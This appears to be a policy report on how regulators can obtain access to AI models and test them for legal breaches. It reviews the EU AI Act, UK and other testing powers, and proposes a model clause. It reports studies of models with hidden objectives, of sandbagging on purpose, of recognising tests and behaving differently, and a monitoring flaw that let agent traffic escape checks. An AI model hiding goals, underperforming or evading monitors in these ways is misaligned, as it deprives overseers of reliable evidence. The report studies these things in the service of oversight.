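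*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective without knowing what it was, and three succeeded. Goyal and colleagues write that access to the weights and training data led to the discovery, and that the team with only API access did not find the objective.

This evidence is striking, but it comes from only one such team and one model. Those who succeeded had access to both the weights and the training data, so the comparison does not show which an investigator needs more.

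Researchers have since repeated parts of the game. One group replaced the human teams with AI agents so that the game could be run many times on the same model. *Diff Mining* compares the scores that different versions of a model give to possible next words. On an open copy of the 2025 model, this method easily found words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller test, in which researchers planted three objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert brand, in models from two families. They recovered all three from the activations, but they did so by comparing transcripts that already showed the behaviour with normal ones.

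AuditBench is a much larger test, and its results are less favourable to white-box methods. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid confessing. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time.

The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat, and in 58.0%, its best result, when another AI model wrote many varied texts for the suspect model to continue. Tools that used activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models with stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered it by almost four percentage points.

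The agent often had useful evidence but failed to understand it. In one case, a white-box tool found activity related to the input and output formats of programming competitions. The model's hidden behaviour was cheating on coding tests, but the agent asked the model general questions about puzzles. An expert might have made the connection. Sheshadri and colleagues also did not give the agent the training data, so their results do not directly contradict those of the 2025 game.

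To run the tools that did best, an investigator has to control the raw text that the model continues, sometimes including the first words of its own answer. Customers using an ordinary chat window cannot do this, so an investigator may need the company's help even for a test that looks only at outputs.

A planted fault may also be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow extra training can leave unusually clear traces inside a model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that succeed in these games would also succeed on behaviour that arises by itself. The games are probably most relevant when a developer is accused of deliberately building something into its model.

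### Measuring what a model can do

An investigator can establish that a model has a dangerous capability without inspecting its weights if the model demonstrates it, for example by producing a working cyberattack through a public chatbot. A failed attempt to get such an output is much harder to interpret, because the model may have refused, a filter may have blocked the answer, or the investigator may have prompted it poorly.

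*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving evaluators access to more than the released product. A "helpful-only" version has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so evaluators can see more of what the model can do. They should also be able to switch off the filters. Letting them fine-tune the model may bring out abilities that no prompt does, and it also shows what someone who stole the weights could do.

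Officials can test and fine-tune a helpful-only version of a model without seeing its weights, though developers often withhold this access. A company can provide the model through an interface and let officials submit examples for fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues group it with white-box methods, so an order should specify fine-tuning explicitly.

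Log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each word, can replace a lot of repeated sampling. If a model gives a particular short answer once in 1,000 attempts, an investigator needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the investigator can calculate the chance of that exact wording directly. This works less well for a long answer that the model could word in thousands of ways.

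Some models may also conceal what they can do, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by the UK AI Security Institute and others, tested whether experts could detect this. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed in some tests, and another team of three or four people had to identify those two.

The investigators first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations, but classified only one of the five models correctly. With a further 80 hours and the ability to train the models, they got two right, which is still worse than tossing a coin. They had access to internals throughout, so access alone was not enough to classify the models reliably.

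Fine-tuning on a single correct example of the task restored the full performance of the sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. An investigator could therefore use fine-tuning to show that a capability exists, but the improvement alone would not prove an allegation that the developer trained the model to hide it.

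Taylor and colleagues used only ten models, including those in a trial game, and one team of investigators. Their way of making a model underperform may also be unusually easy to reverse. Jordan Taylor has since been more optimistic about finding planted goals, writing in a personal comment on the UK institute's 2026 study of AI oversight that investigators can usually find such goals if the model is aware of them, but that this may become harder as models improve.

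Access also depends on how much time evaluators have. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had only about a week. That is enough time to run existing tests, but seldom enough to design a new one or repeat one that went wrong.

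### When a model recognises a test

Any test of behaviour rests on the assumption that the model behaves similarly in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, by having them classify 746 transcripts drawn from both. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three leading American developers did better than its predecessors.

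Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what the models would notice without prompting, because a direct question draws attention to the possibility of a test. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

A model's ability to recognise tests could greatly distort an investigation's results. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and gives dangerous advice in only 0.5% of those, but in 5% of real conversations. Investigators would measure a rate of 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%, less than a third of the true figure. Tests can also overstate the danger, since a model may behave worse in a simulation because nothing there has real consequences. A company could dispute a damaging result on those grounds.

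Reading a model's answers is a poor way to find out whether it noticed it was being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous version identified evaluations less often but mentioned them more.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar gap in six open-weight models. A probe of the activations could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model had detected a test. The probe's score for a prompt also barely predicted whether the model would mention the test. The paper describes one case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because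 the model so often said that it was being tested.

However, recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes mixed results. In some experiments, making a model more or less aware of a test changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect varied. Another study added or removed statements about being tested from the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers.

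An investigator with white-box access can try to correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to do this, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. The researchers already knew how the model behaved with real users because they had trained it to behave that way, but an investigator would not have that knowledge.

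Logs offer a simpler way to check whether a model behaves differently in tests and in real use. If it refuses a certain request in every test but fulfils it in 3% of similar real conversations, the investigator has evidence of the difference without having to explain it. The investigator also doesn't have to establish what the model noticed, so in many cases it makes sense to ask for the logs before the activations.

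### Working from past outputs alone

Sometimes a regulator has a record of what a system did but can't run the system again. A common solution is to train a surrogate model to mimic the recorded behavior, then test the surrogate instead.

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, show how easily a company could dispute the result. They repeated a study by The Markup, a news organisation, of how Amazon ranks products. They trained several mimics that predicted Amazon's rankings with 69% to 72% accuracy, but standard explanation methods identified different factors as important for different mimics. Amazon could reply that the findings described the mimic and not its own system.

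The method that Rawal and colleagues propose uses the recorded decisions directly. It estimates how much each known fact about a case helps to predict the system's output:

output ≈ F(f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + G)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the facts, such as a product's brand or its number of reviews, and each f is that fact's contribution. G is the estimate before any facts are known, and F turns the total into a probability when the output is a yes or no. During training, the method hides random selections of the facts so that it learns what each one contributes when others are missing.

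On the Amazon data, the method confirmed that the most important factor was whether the product was an Amazon brand. It also found that whether Amazon was the seller mattered, which the mimics had not shown. Rawal and colleagues also tried the method on models designed to hide their use of race or gender from explanation tools. It identified the hidden factor as the most important in more than 89% of cases. The rate for two widely used tools, which work by altering the inputs, almost never exceeded 5%.

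The method shows what predicts a decision, not what caused it. If Amazon's own products also arrive faster, for example, the ranking system may be rewarding speed rather than ownership. An investigator could test this by running the system on pairs of products that differ in only one respect, but that requires black-box access. The method also depends on complete and genuine records, so it can't reveal that a company left out embarrassing decisions.

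### The least access for each allegation

The table matches common allegations to the least access that could establish them. The matches are partly judgement calls, because nobody has tested most of them in a real investigation. Where the law requires only that the company follow a procedure, the regulator may not need the model at all.

| Alleged breach | Least access that can establish it | What to watch for |
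|---|---|---|
| The company misstated its test results or skipped a required assessment | Internal documents; no access to the model | The original tests may themselves have been poor |
| The system took a harmful action on a particular day | Logs, with the version, prompts and settings in use (grey-box) | A rerun shows only that the action was possible |
| The system treats groups unequally | Many black-box queries, or a complete record of past decisions | Too few queries can hide a real gap |
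| A platform favours its own products | Past outputs for the pattern; black-box queries or live settings for the cause | A mimic may not work like the real system |
| The company gave the regulator answers from a different input or model | A supervised run on a verified copy; activations can support a suspicion | Bare predictions reveal nothing, and the company could fake activations |
| The model has a dangerous capability | Black-box access if a prompt brings it out; otherwise a helpful-only version and fine-tuning | A failed test does not prove that the capability is absent |
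| The model behaves worse in service than in tests | Logs of real use to compare with the test results (grey-box) | The model may have recognised the test without mentioning it |
| The model deceives its users | Outputs and evidence of the truth; logs or system prompts if the allegation is that it had instructions to deceive | Lie detectors can fail on new kinds of lies |
| The developer trained a hidden objective into the model | Training data and records, with staff messages to show intent; outputs may reveal the objective itself | Methods that find planted objectives may miss natural ones |
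| The developer used unlawful training data | Training data and its sources; outputs suffice only if the model reproduces the material | A model may not reproduce everything it learned from |

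## Legal powers to test a model

The legal power to copy a company's files does not necessarily include the power to run its model. Some legislators have therefore created separate testing powers, first for online platforms and, since August 2026, for general-purpose AI models in the EU.

Some of these laws let a regulator order the company to run a test and hand over the results. Others require the company to give officials access so they can run the test themselves. Access is safer if officials suspect the company of swapping answers, because a company that runs the test also controls which model produces the answers.

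### Ordering a company to run the test

Section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* allows Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, to require a company to generate information as well as hand over what it already has. Ofcom can also require the company to let an authorised person watch remotely while an algorithm runs or is tested. It must use the power proportionately and give at least seven days' notice of any remote viewing.

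The Act does not expressly say that Ofcom can order a test. In a footnote to its *Online safety information gathering guidance*, Ofcom infers the power from a phrase about tests "of a kind required" by a notice. That reading seems right, since the phrase would make little sense otherwise. But a company could still contest it in court, so a new law should grant the power expressly.

Under the guidance, Ofcom sets the conditions for a test, usually after sending the company a draft. It may supply its own test data, for example to see whether a detection system catches a particular kind of illegal content, or it may tell the company how to assemble data from its service. It prefers a separate test server because testing on the live service could slow the service down for users. The company's employees run the test while Ofcom watches, normally through screen sharing, and Ofcom cannot control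 the system directly.

A dishonest company could therefore prepare for the date or show officials a different model. The main deterrent is punishment. Knowingly giving false information is a crime, and Ofcom can require the company to name a senior manager, who also commits an offence if they fail to take all reasonable steps to prevent that.

Ofcom expects to ask mostly for totals and averages, which protects users' privacy but can hide a problem. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 4% of its conversations with 13-year-olds, who account for 5% of all conversations, and never gives it to anyone else. The overall rate is only 0.05 × 4% = 0.2%. A regulator that suspects harm to children should therefore order results by age group.

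Ofcom can also send a notice to a company that does not run a platform, if the company appears able to generate the information Ofcom needs. If a video service uses another company's model to detect harmful posts, Ofcom could order that developer to test the model but not to let officials watch, because the remote viewing power covers only regulated services and certain connected businesses, such as app stores.

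Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up* (2026) explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot itself and the chatbot neither searches multiple websites or databases nor can generate pornography. For this reason, Ofcom could investigate X over images made with Grok but not the standalone Grok service. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the government to bring such chatbots within Ofcom's remit, and Linklaters expected the government to make the necessary regulations by the end of the year.

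Ofcom does not appear to have announced a compulsory test yet. In May, it was "exploring" remote inspections and independent audits to check what platforms had told it about children's feeds (Ofcom, 2026). In July, it opened a case on whether TikTok protects children from harmful content, with a possible fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with duties to protect children* (2026) mentions formal powers to gather evidence, but not a test. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October that Ofcom had not known what Grok did with "nudification" until it investigated (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

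Section 69 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gives the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) a more explicit power. The CMA can require a very large digital company that has "strategic market status" under the Act to perform a specified demonstration or test, and to vary its usual conduct for some of its users.

Making a firm change its conduct can help to establish a cause. For example, the CMA could require a search engine to remove a suspected preference for its own services from the results shown to a random half of a sample of users, then compare what the two halves click on. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google strategic market status in general search, including the AI-written summaries above the results but not the Gemini assistant. It does not appear to have announced a compulsory test under section 69.

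### Access to platforms' algorithms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives the Commission access to the algorithms of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 69, officials inspecting a company can require it to give them access to its IT systems, algorithms and data handling, and to explain how they work. Under Article 72, the Commission can monitor compliance without visiting the premises by ordering the company to provide access to its databases and algorithms, and can also order it to keep documents.

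Neither article specifies what access to an algorithm includes. It could mean only reading the code, which would leave out most of what a learned ranking model does, or it could also mean running the model on inputs that officials choose. The Commission has good grounds for the wider interpretation, since access to an algorithm is of little use if officials cannot find out what it does, but a company could dispute that interpretation and delay a test.

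In January 2025 the Commission asked X for access to some of its commercial APIs to examine how the platform moderated content and how accounts went viral. The request gave officials a way to study real posts, but it was not a test of the ranking model on inputs they chose. The Commission does not appear to have announced such a test.

### From a request for information to an evaluation

For general-purpose models, the EU usually starts by requesting documents. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires and any other information necessary to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. The provider's lawyers may answer, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is wrong.

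Article 92 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to assess compliance, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate such risks across the EU.

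A provider may try to block a compliance evaluation by arguing that the AI Office has not asked for enough information yet. The Office can prepare for this by asking a question that only a test could answer, such as how often the current version of the model submits forms without permission in 10,000 runs of a given task. If the provider replies that it has never measured this, its documents are insufficient.

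The EU AI Office can evaluate a model for systemic risk without an earlier request or a suspected breach. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's powers as escalating from documents to evaluations to measures. Officials will probably use them in that order, but they can start with an evaluation if the concern is systemic risk. An alert from the EU's Scientific Panel can prompt an evaluation, but Article 92 does not require one.

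The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards before the European Commission requests access. The request must give reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for failing to comply. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows all these steps before the Commission opens formal proceedings.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate, and this power does not depend on an evaluation.

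The implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a breach appears likely on first examination.

### What the Commission can ask to use

Article 2 of the implementing regulation lists the kinds of access the Commission may require. The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, tools, components, conditions and deadline. The access must also suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission cannot routinely demand everything on the list.

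The most basic item is access through an API. The decision can also set minimum standards for latency (the delay before a reply) and throughput (the number of requests the model handles in a given time). Without them, a provider could give officials access but allow too few simultaneous tasks for them to finish by the deadline. For example, a test of 10,000 half-hour agent tasks takes 500 hours, or about three weeks, if officials can run 10 at once, but 25 hours if they can run 200.

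The regulation does not define "internal access". The term probably covers interfaces and versions that only staff use, such as a model without its usual filters. The decision should name these versions, since a provider could otherwise offer an internal copy of the public product.

Officials could read the source code to find the fixed rules around the model, such as filters and the rules that decide which model receives each request. They could also look for code that recognises a regulator's account and treats it differently, as Volkswagen's software did with emissions tests.

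Officials who have a model's weights can examine its activations, calculate gradients to search for harmful inputs, and compare copies of the model. Weights are the most sensitive item on the list, so officials should not receive them for an evaluation that needs only outputs.

The hosting infrastructure consists of the computers and software that run the model. A very large model needs specialised machines that a regulator may not own. If officials use the provider's machines, they can test the model without moving its weights. They can also check the deployment records to see whether customers use the version under test.

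Access to "inspect and modify the system state" allows officials to pause an agent during a conversation, see its instructions and memory, change one item and let it continue. In the hypothetical case of an agent that steers clients to a fraudulent product, officials could run the agent from just before the recommendation, 500 times with a suspect document and 500 times without it. If the agent recommends the product 40 times with the document and twice without it, the document is very probably part of the cause. The regulation does not specify whether "system state" includes activations, so the decision should mention them if officials need them.

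The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, so officials do not have to know in advance which internal tools exist. If a company says something is technically impossible, officials can ask whether any employee can do it. However, employees have different permissions and perhaps none can see everything, so it would be safer to name the relevant jobs in the request.

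The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging that would record what officials do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. If the provider could read the test questions, it would learn what officials suspect and could train the model to pass the next round.

Switching off the provider's logs removes an independent record of the test. If officials then report 30 failures in 1,000 runs, the provider has no record of its own to check the count against. The AI Office therefore needs to save every input and output, with the settings and the hash of the version tested. The provider may also have good reason to worry about a model without safeguards running unmonitored. One compromise would be to record who connected and when, but not what they asked.

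The Commission seems to have the better case that Article 92 covers weights, although the article mentions only APIs, technical means, tools and source code. It covers "further appropriate technical means and tools" in general, and source code is only an example. A provider could argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislature had not granted, because an EU implementing act cannot add essential elements to the law it implements. No court appears to have ruled on this yet.

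The regulation's list of items is open-ended, but it does not mention earlier checkpoints, training data, fine-tuning or versions without refusal training. Providers must give access to all the elements of the model needed for the evaluation, which is a good argument for including a version without refusal training. Training data is harder to describe as an element of the model, so officials may have to request it under Article 91.

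By early December, the Commission had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, but it does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92.

### The right of entry and its limits

Article 75a of the EU AI Act, added in 2026, gives the AI Office the powers of a traditional inspector. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy data on any medium, question staff on the spot and seal records during an inspection. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. The Office can also order a company to keep data and documents. It can use these powers before it formally opens an investigation.

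Article 75a covers AI systems, not the models themselves. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for certain products, critical infrastructure, financial institutions and some public authorities. It also supervises AI systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT would normally fall in the first group because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models.

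| Power | Investigation of a model (Articles 91 to 93) | Investigation of a system (Article 75a) |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | Yes | Yes |
| Require access for testing | Yes, in detail, including weights | Yes, to the "AI system"; weights are not listed |
| Enter premises and copy records | No | Yes, in the EU |
| Question staff on the spot | No | Yes, during an inspection |
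| Seal premises or records | No | Yes, during an inspection |
| Order the company to keep evidence | No express power | Yes |
| Recover the costs of enforcement | No express power | Yes, where the company did not comply |

The AI Office therefore cannot use any of the inspection powers against a provider it is investigating only over its model. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* lists seven articles on the supervision of model providers, and none of their titles mentions inspections. Article 89 allows the AI Office to take "necessary actions" to monitor these providers. Article 72 of the Digital Services Act uses similar words but expressly adds access to algorithms and an order to keep documents. A court might conclude that legislators would have done the same in Article 89 if they had wanted the AI Office to have these powers.

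If the AI Office suspects that a developer skipped a required risk assessment for a powerful model, it can demand the assessment and test the model. However, it cannot arrive unannounced and copy the messages of the people who should have done the assessment. It has to ask the company for those messages and trust it to hand over all of them. The power to test a model is more detailed, but it is separate from the powers that would best show what the developer knew.

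No express power in the section on models allows the Commission to make a provider keep an old checkpoint. This is especially awkward because, under the implementing regulation, the Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and a request for information or access restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. An access decision that names the checkpoint would help, since a provider that then deleted it could be fined for failing to give access. But the AI Office must first consult the Board and satisfy the conditions for an evaluation, and the provider could delete the checkpoint in the meantime.

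Many cases will involve both a model and a system. If the AI Office lawfully inspects a company over its chatbot, it may use what it finds "only for the purpose of this Regulation", which seems to include the rules on models. But it should not open a weak case about a chatbot just to gain entry to the company's premises. It must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, and the EU's Court of Justice can review its decision.

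This route is also available only if the company might have breached a duty that applies to the system. Christoph noted in May that the legislative package that widened the Office's authority over systems would also delay the duties for high-risk systems, possibly until December 2027. A developer that releases only weights, or uses a research model only inside the company, may have no relevant system.

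The European Commission's *Article 92*, consolidated in July 2026, shows no changes to the evaluation power from the amendments that created Article 75a. A short amendment could extend the inspection and retention powers to Articles 91 to 93.

### How large the fines can be

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether the provider breaks its main duties, ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer, refuses access or fails to take a required measure. The Commission must first find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

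Christoph instead gives a limit of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, which does not match Article 101. These figures may have been taken from Article 99(5), where they apply to misleading answers in investigations of AI systems. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million under Article 101 but €200 million under Christoph's figures.

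A high maximum fine for refusing a test makes sense, because a company might otherwise prefer a small fine for blocking the test to a large one for what it would reveal. But Article 101 grants only the power to impose fines, although it mentions "periodic penalty payments" when it explains how to set an amount. Without a clear daily penalty like the one in competition cases, a provider of a general-purpose model may be able to delay a test for months and pay nothing until the Commission fines it.

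### What other countries allow

US federal law gives no agency a general power to require developers to submit general-purpose models for government testing. The FTC can demand records and written answers, but its statute does not expressly let it order a new experiment, so a company could contest such an order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers.

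California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, with each new model, to describe their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not let officials test a model, and a developer that uses no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

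New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and provides for an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee them, but it doesn't give that office an express power to run a model.

UK regulators have the testing powers described above over platforms and large digital companies. Data protection law also lets the Information Commissioner enter premises and observe how a company processes personal data, which could include watching it run a model on that data. The AI Security Institute tests leading models far more thoroughly, but it has no statutory power to compel access.

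South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Article 40 lets the science ministry demand materials and send officials to a company's premises to examine records if it suspects certain breaches. Officials can therefore enter premises to investigate suspected breaches of a model's safety duties, which the AI Office cannot do, but the article does not expressly let them run the model. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly €20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

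China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI apply to services for the public. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give "necessary" technical and data support, which is broad enough to include a test. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. For this assessment, a 2024 technical standard requires the provider to test the model with at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. These tests mostly cover political and other prohibited content, so passing them is little evidence of whether a model could, for example, help with a cyberattack.

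| Jurisdiction | Order the company to run a test | Let officials test the model themselves | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Possible as a request for information, but not express | Yes, for general-purpose models | No right of entry in a case about a model alone |
| UK | Yes, for regulated platforms and certain large digital companies | Mostly watching; AI Security Institute tests need consent | Some chatbots remain outside the Online Safety Act |
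| US federal | No general power | By agreement | Companies can refuse |
| California | No | No | The law relies on disclosure |
| New York | No express power | No express power | The law takes effect in 2027 |
| South Korea | No express power | No express power | Very low fines |
| China | Yes, through security assessments | Probably, as part of an inspection | Focus on prohibited content |

One proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to hand over code, weights and training data on request, and could not release a system without taking part. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

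A Michigan bill from 2025, HB 4668, would instead make large developers hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would mainly check whether a developer had followed its own safety plan. The audit could reveal a skipped procedure, but the auditor might never run the model. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which included a similar audit requirement. A legislature that wants independent measurements has to require tests as well as audits.

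### A model clause

The clause below would let the regulator order tests or perform them itself, on models as well as systems. It would need accompanying rules on secrecy and security.

> 1. The authority may test a model, or order its developer to test it, if documents and written answers cannot settle a stated question about compliance or serious risk. It does not have to show first that the developer broke the law.

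A test is more intrusive than a letter, so the authority should have a reason for ordering one. But it should not have to prove a breach first, because then it could never use a test to find out whether there was one. The reference to ordering a test means the authority does not have to rely on the kind of inference that Ofcom does.

> 2. The written decision must state the question, the model versions and settings, the access required and the deadline. It may cover earlier versions and versions used only inside the company.

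The public product may have changed since the incident, and an incident during internal use may involve a version that was never released to customers. The decision states the question to be answered, so the developer and a court can judge whether each item is necessary to answer it.

> 3. If the question requires it, access may include weights, activations, training data, prompts, filters, logs and a version of the model without safeguards. Officials may fine-tune a copy and change its inputs or internal state during a test.

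The clause lists the items instead of using the term "white-box access", and it includes training data and fine-tuning, which the EU regulation does not mention. The words "where the question requires it" prevent officials from demanding weights when a few thousand queries could settle the case.

> 4. Officials may run the test on the developer's machines or supervise staff who do so. The developer must help them confirm that the version tested is the one named in the decision.

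Officials may lack the machines to run a large model, and the weights are safer if they stay where they are. Checking the version makes it harder for a developer to substitute a better-behaved model.

> 5. The developer must provide enough speed and capacity to finish the test by the deadline, and any access that its own staff would have for similar work.

A slow connection can prevent a test as effectively as a refusal. Officials can ask staff which internal tools they normally use instead of guessing the tools' names.

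> 6. The developer may record who connected and when, but may not record the content of the test or train the model on it. The authority must keep a complete record of every run.

The developer can't learn the questions before a repeat test, but it can still detect an intruder. The authority must record successful runs as well as failures, so that nobody can report only the worst results.

> 7. Once the developer receives a notice from the authority, it must keep the named versions and everything needed to run them, even while it challenges the decision.

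The regulator can issue the notice before its full decision, which takes longer to write. The duty to keep the model continues during a lawsuit, because the developer could otherwise delay the case and delete the model before the judge ruled.

> 8. Officials may enter the places where staff develop or run the model, copy relevant records and question staff about them. If the developer refuses entry, officials need a judge's permission.

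A power to question engineers during a test fills a gap in the EU's powers over model providers. Officials may need to ask, for example, why the model suddenly refuses every request.

> 9. A developer that refuses, delays or misleads may receive a fine as large as the one for the suspected breach, and a further penalty for each day until it complies.

The first amount ensures that a developer can't save money by refusing a test that would reveal a serious breach. The daily penalty gives the developer a reason to provide access promptly, while the test can still show how the model behaves in service.

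## Limits on the powers: secrets, security, privacy and borders

An agency that collects a developer's secrets becomes a target for anyone who wants to steal them. Companies also object that broad powers could deny them a fair defence, expose their users' private conversations, or extend to countries where the agency has no authority. These worries are reasonable, but most concern how officials examine evidence, so a regulator can often address them while keeping its access to it.

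### The risk of theft

Regulators have held trade secrets for decades, and officials who leak them risk punishment, but that threat doesn't stop hackers. In April 2025 the OCC (2025) told the chief executives of the banks it supervises that an intruder had read its staff's emails through an account with administrator's privileges. The emails and attachments included information that banks had supplied for supervision. Some banks then limited what they shared with the agency, according to InvestmentNews' *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*, although examiners working inside the banks kept their access. A breach can therefore also leave a regulator with less evidence in later cases.

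The European Commission, the AI Office's parent body, has had similar trouble. Bloomberg Government's *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026) reported that hackers attacked the Commission's Amazon cloud account in March 2026 and may have stolen internal data. A spokesman said the attack had not affected the Commission's internal systems.

The theft of a model's weights would be worse than the theft of emails. A thief could run the model without its filters and train it to stop refusing requests, and the developer could never recall the stolen copy. This risk is the companies' strongest argument, and it justifies a rule that officials should normally examine weights without taking them away.

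### Copies, visits and remote access

Officials can test a model on a copy of their own, on the provider's premises, or from a distance through a controlled interface.

| Arrangement | What an investigator can prove | What remains uncertain | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy held by the regulator | How the copy behaves in any test, as often as a court wants to see it | Whether customers used that version, and what safeguards surrounded it | Theft of the weights from the agency |
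| Test on the provider's premises | How the model behaves, which version was in service, and how the company's safeguards worked | Whether staff watched or interfered with the test | Visitors learn secrets unrelated to the case |
| Remote access | How the system responds to the officials' inputs; more if the interface offers activations or fine-tuning | Whether the answers came from the right model | Stolen login details, or copying of the model through its outputs |

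Working on the premises can reveal faults that no copy of the model contains. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week visit to Anthropic by one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The visitor tested some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. Changing a single setting made the software misclassify the agents' traffic, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The visit was voluntary and covered only part of the monitoring, but a regulator with only the weights could not have found this flaw.

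Visitors may also overhear things they did not come to learn, such as a conversation about the next product, and may later take a job with a competitor. Charnock and colleagues collect ways that other fields limit these risks. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank, with read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on that side's secured computers, may not take copies, and have every visit logged. US law bars certain senior bank examiners for a year from working for a bank they supervised.

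The EU's rules for the AI Office's outside experts are weaker on that last point. The European Commission's implementing regulation sets no waiting period before an expert joins a competitor afterwards, although the duty of secrecy continues. The regulation does require the Commission to look for contracts between an expert and any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and to check the expert's security arrangements. The provider can also object to an expert in writing.

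The company may try to watch the test. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that stop evaluators from leaking secrets and the company from observing or influencing the tests. One option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that hides data even from the machine's owner. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. For now, officials testing on the company's premises may have to rely on a locked room and the threat of a fine to keep the company from watching.

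Remote access is the cheapest arrangement and can give officials more access than a customer's account would. An earlier paper by Charnock and colleagues, on tests for dangerous capabilities, discusses "structured access", in which a controlled interface gives evaluators more access than the public has while guarding against misuse. But the login details travel over the internet, and anyone who stole them would have the same privileges as the officials.

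It therefore makes sense for the regulator to test behaviour remotely, examine weights and live safeguards on the company's premises, and take a copy only if the company might destroy or alter its own. The regulator could keep that copy encrypted while a court holds the key. A thief could not then use a stolen copy, and the company could not end the case by deleting the original.

### What an interface can leak

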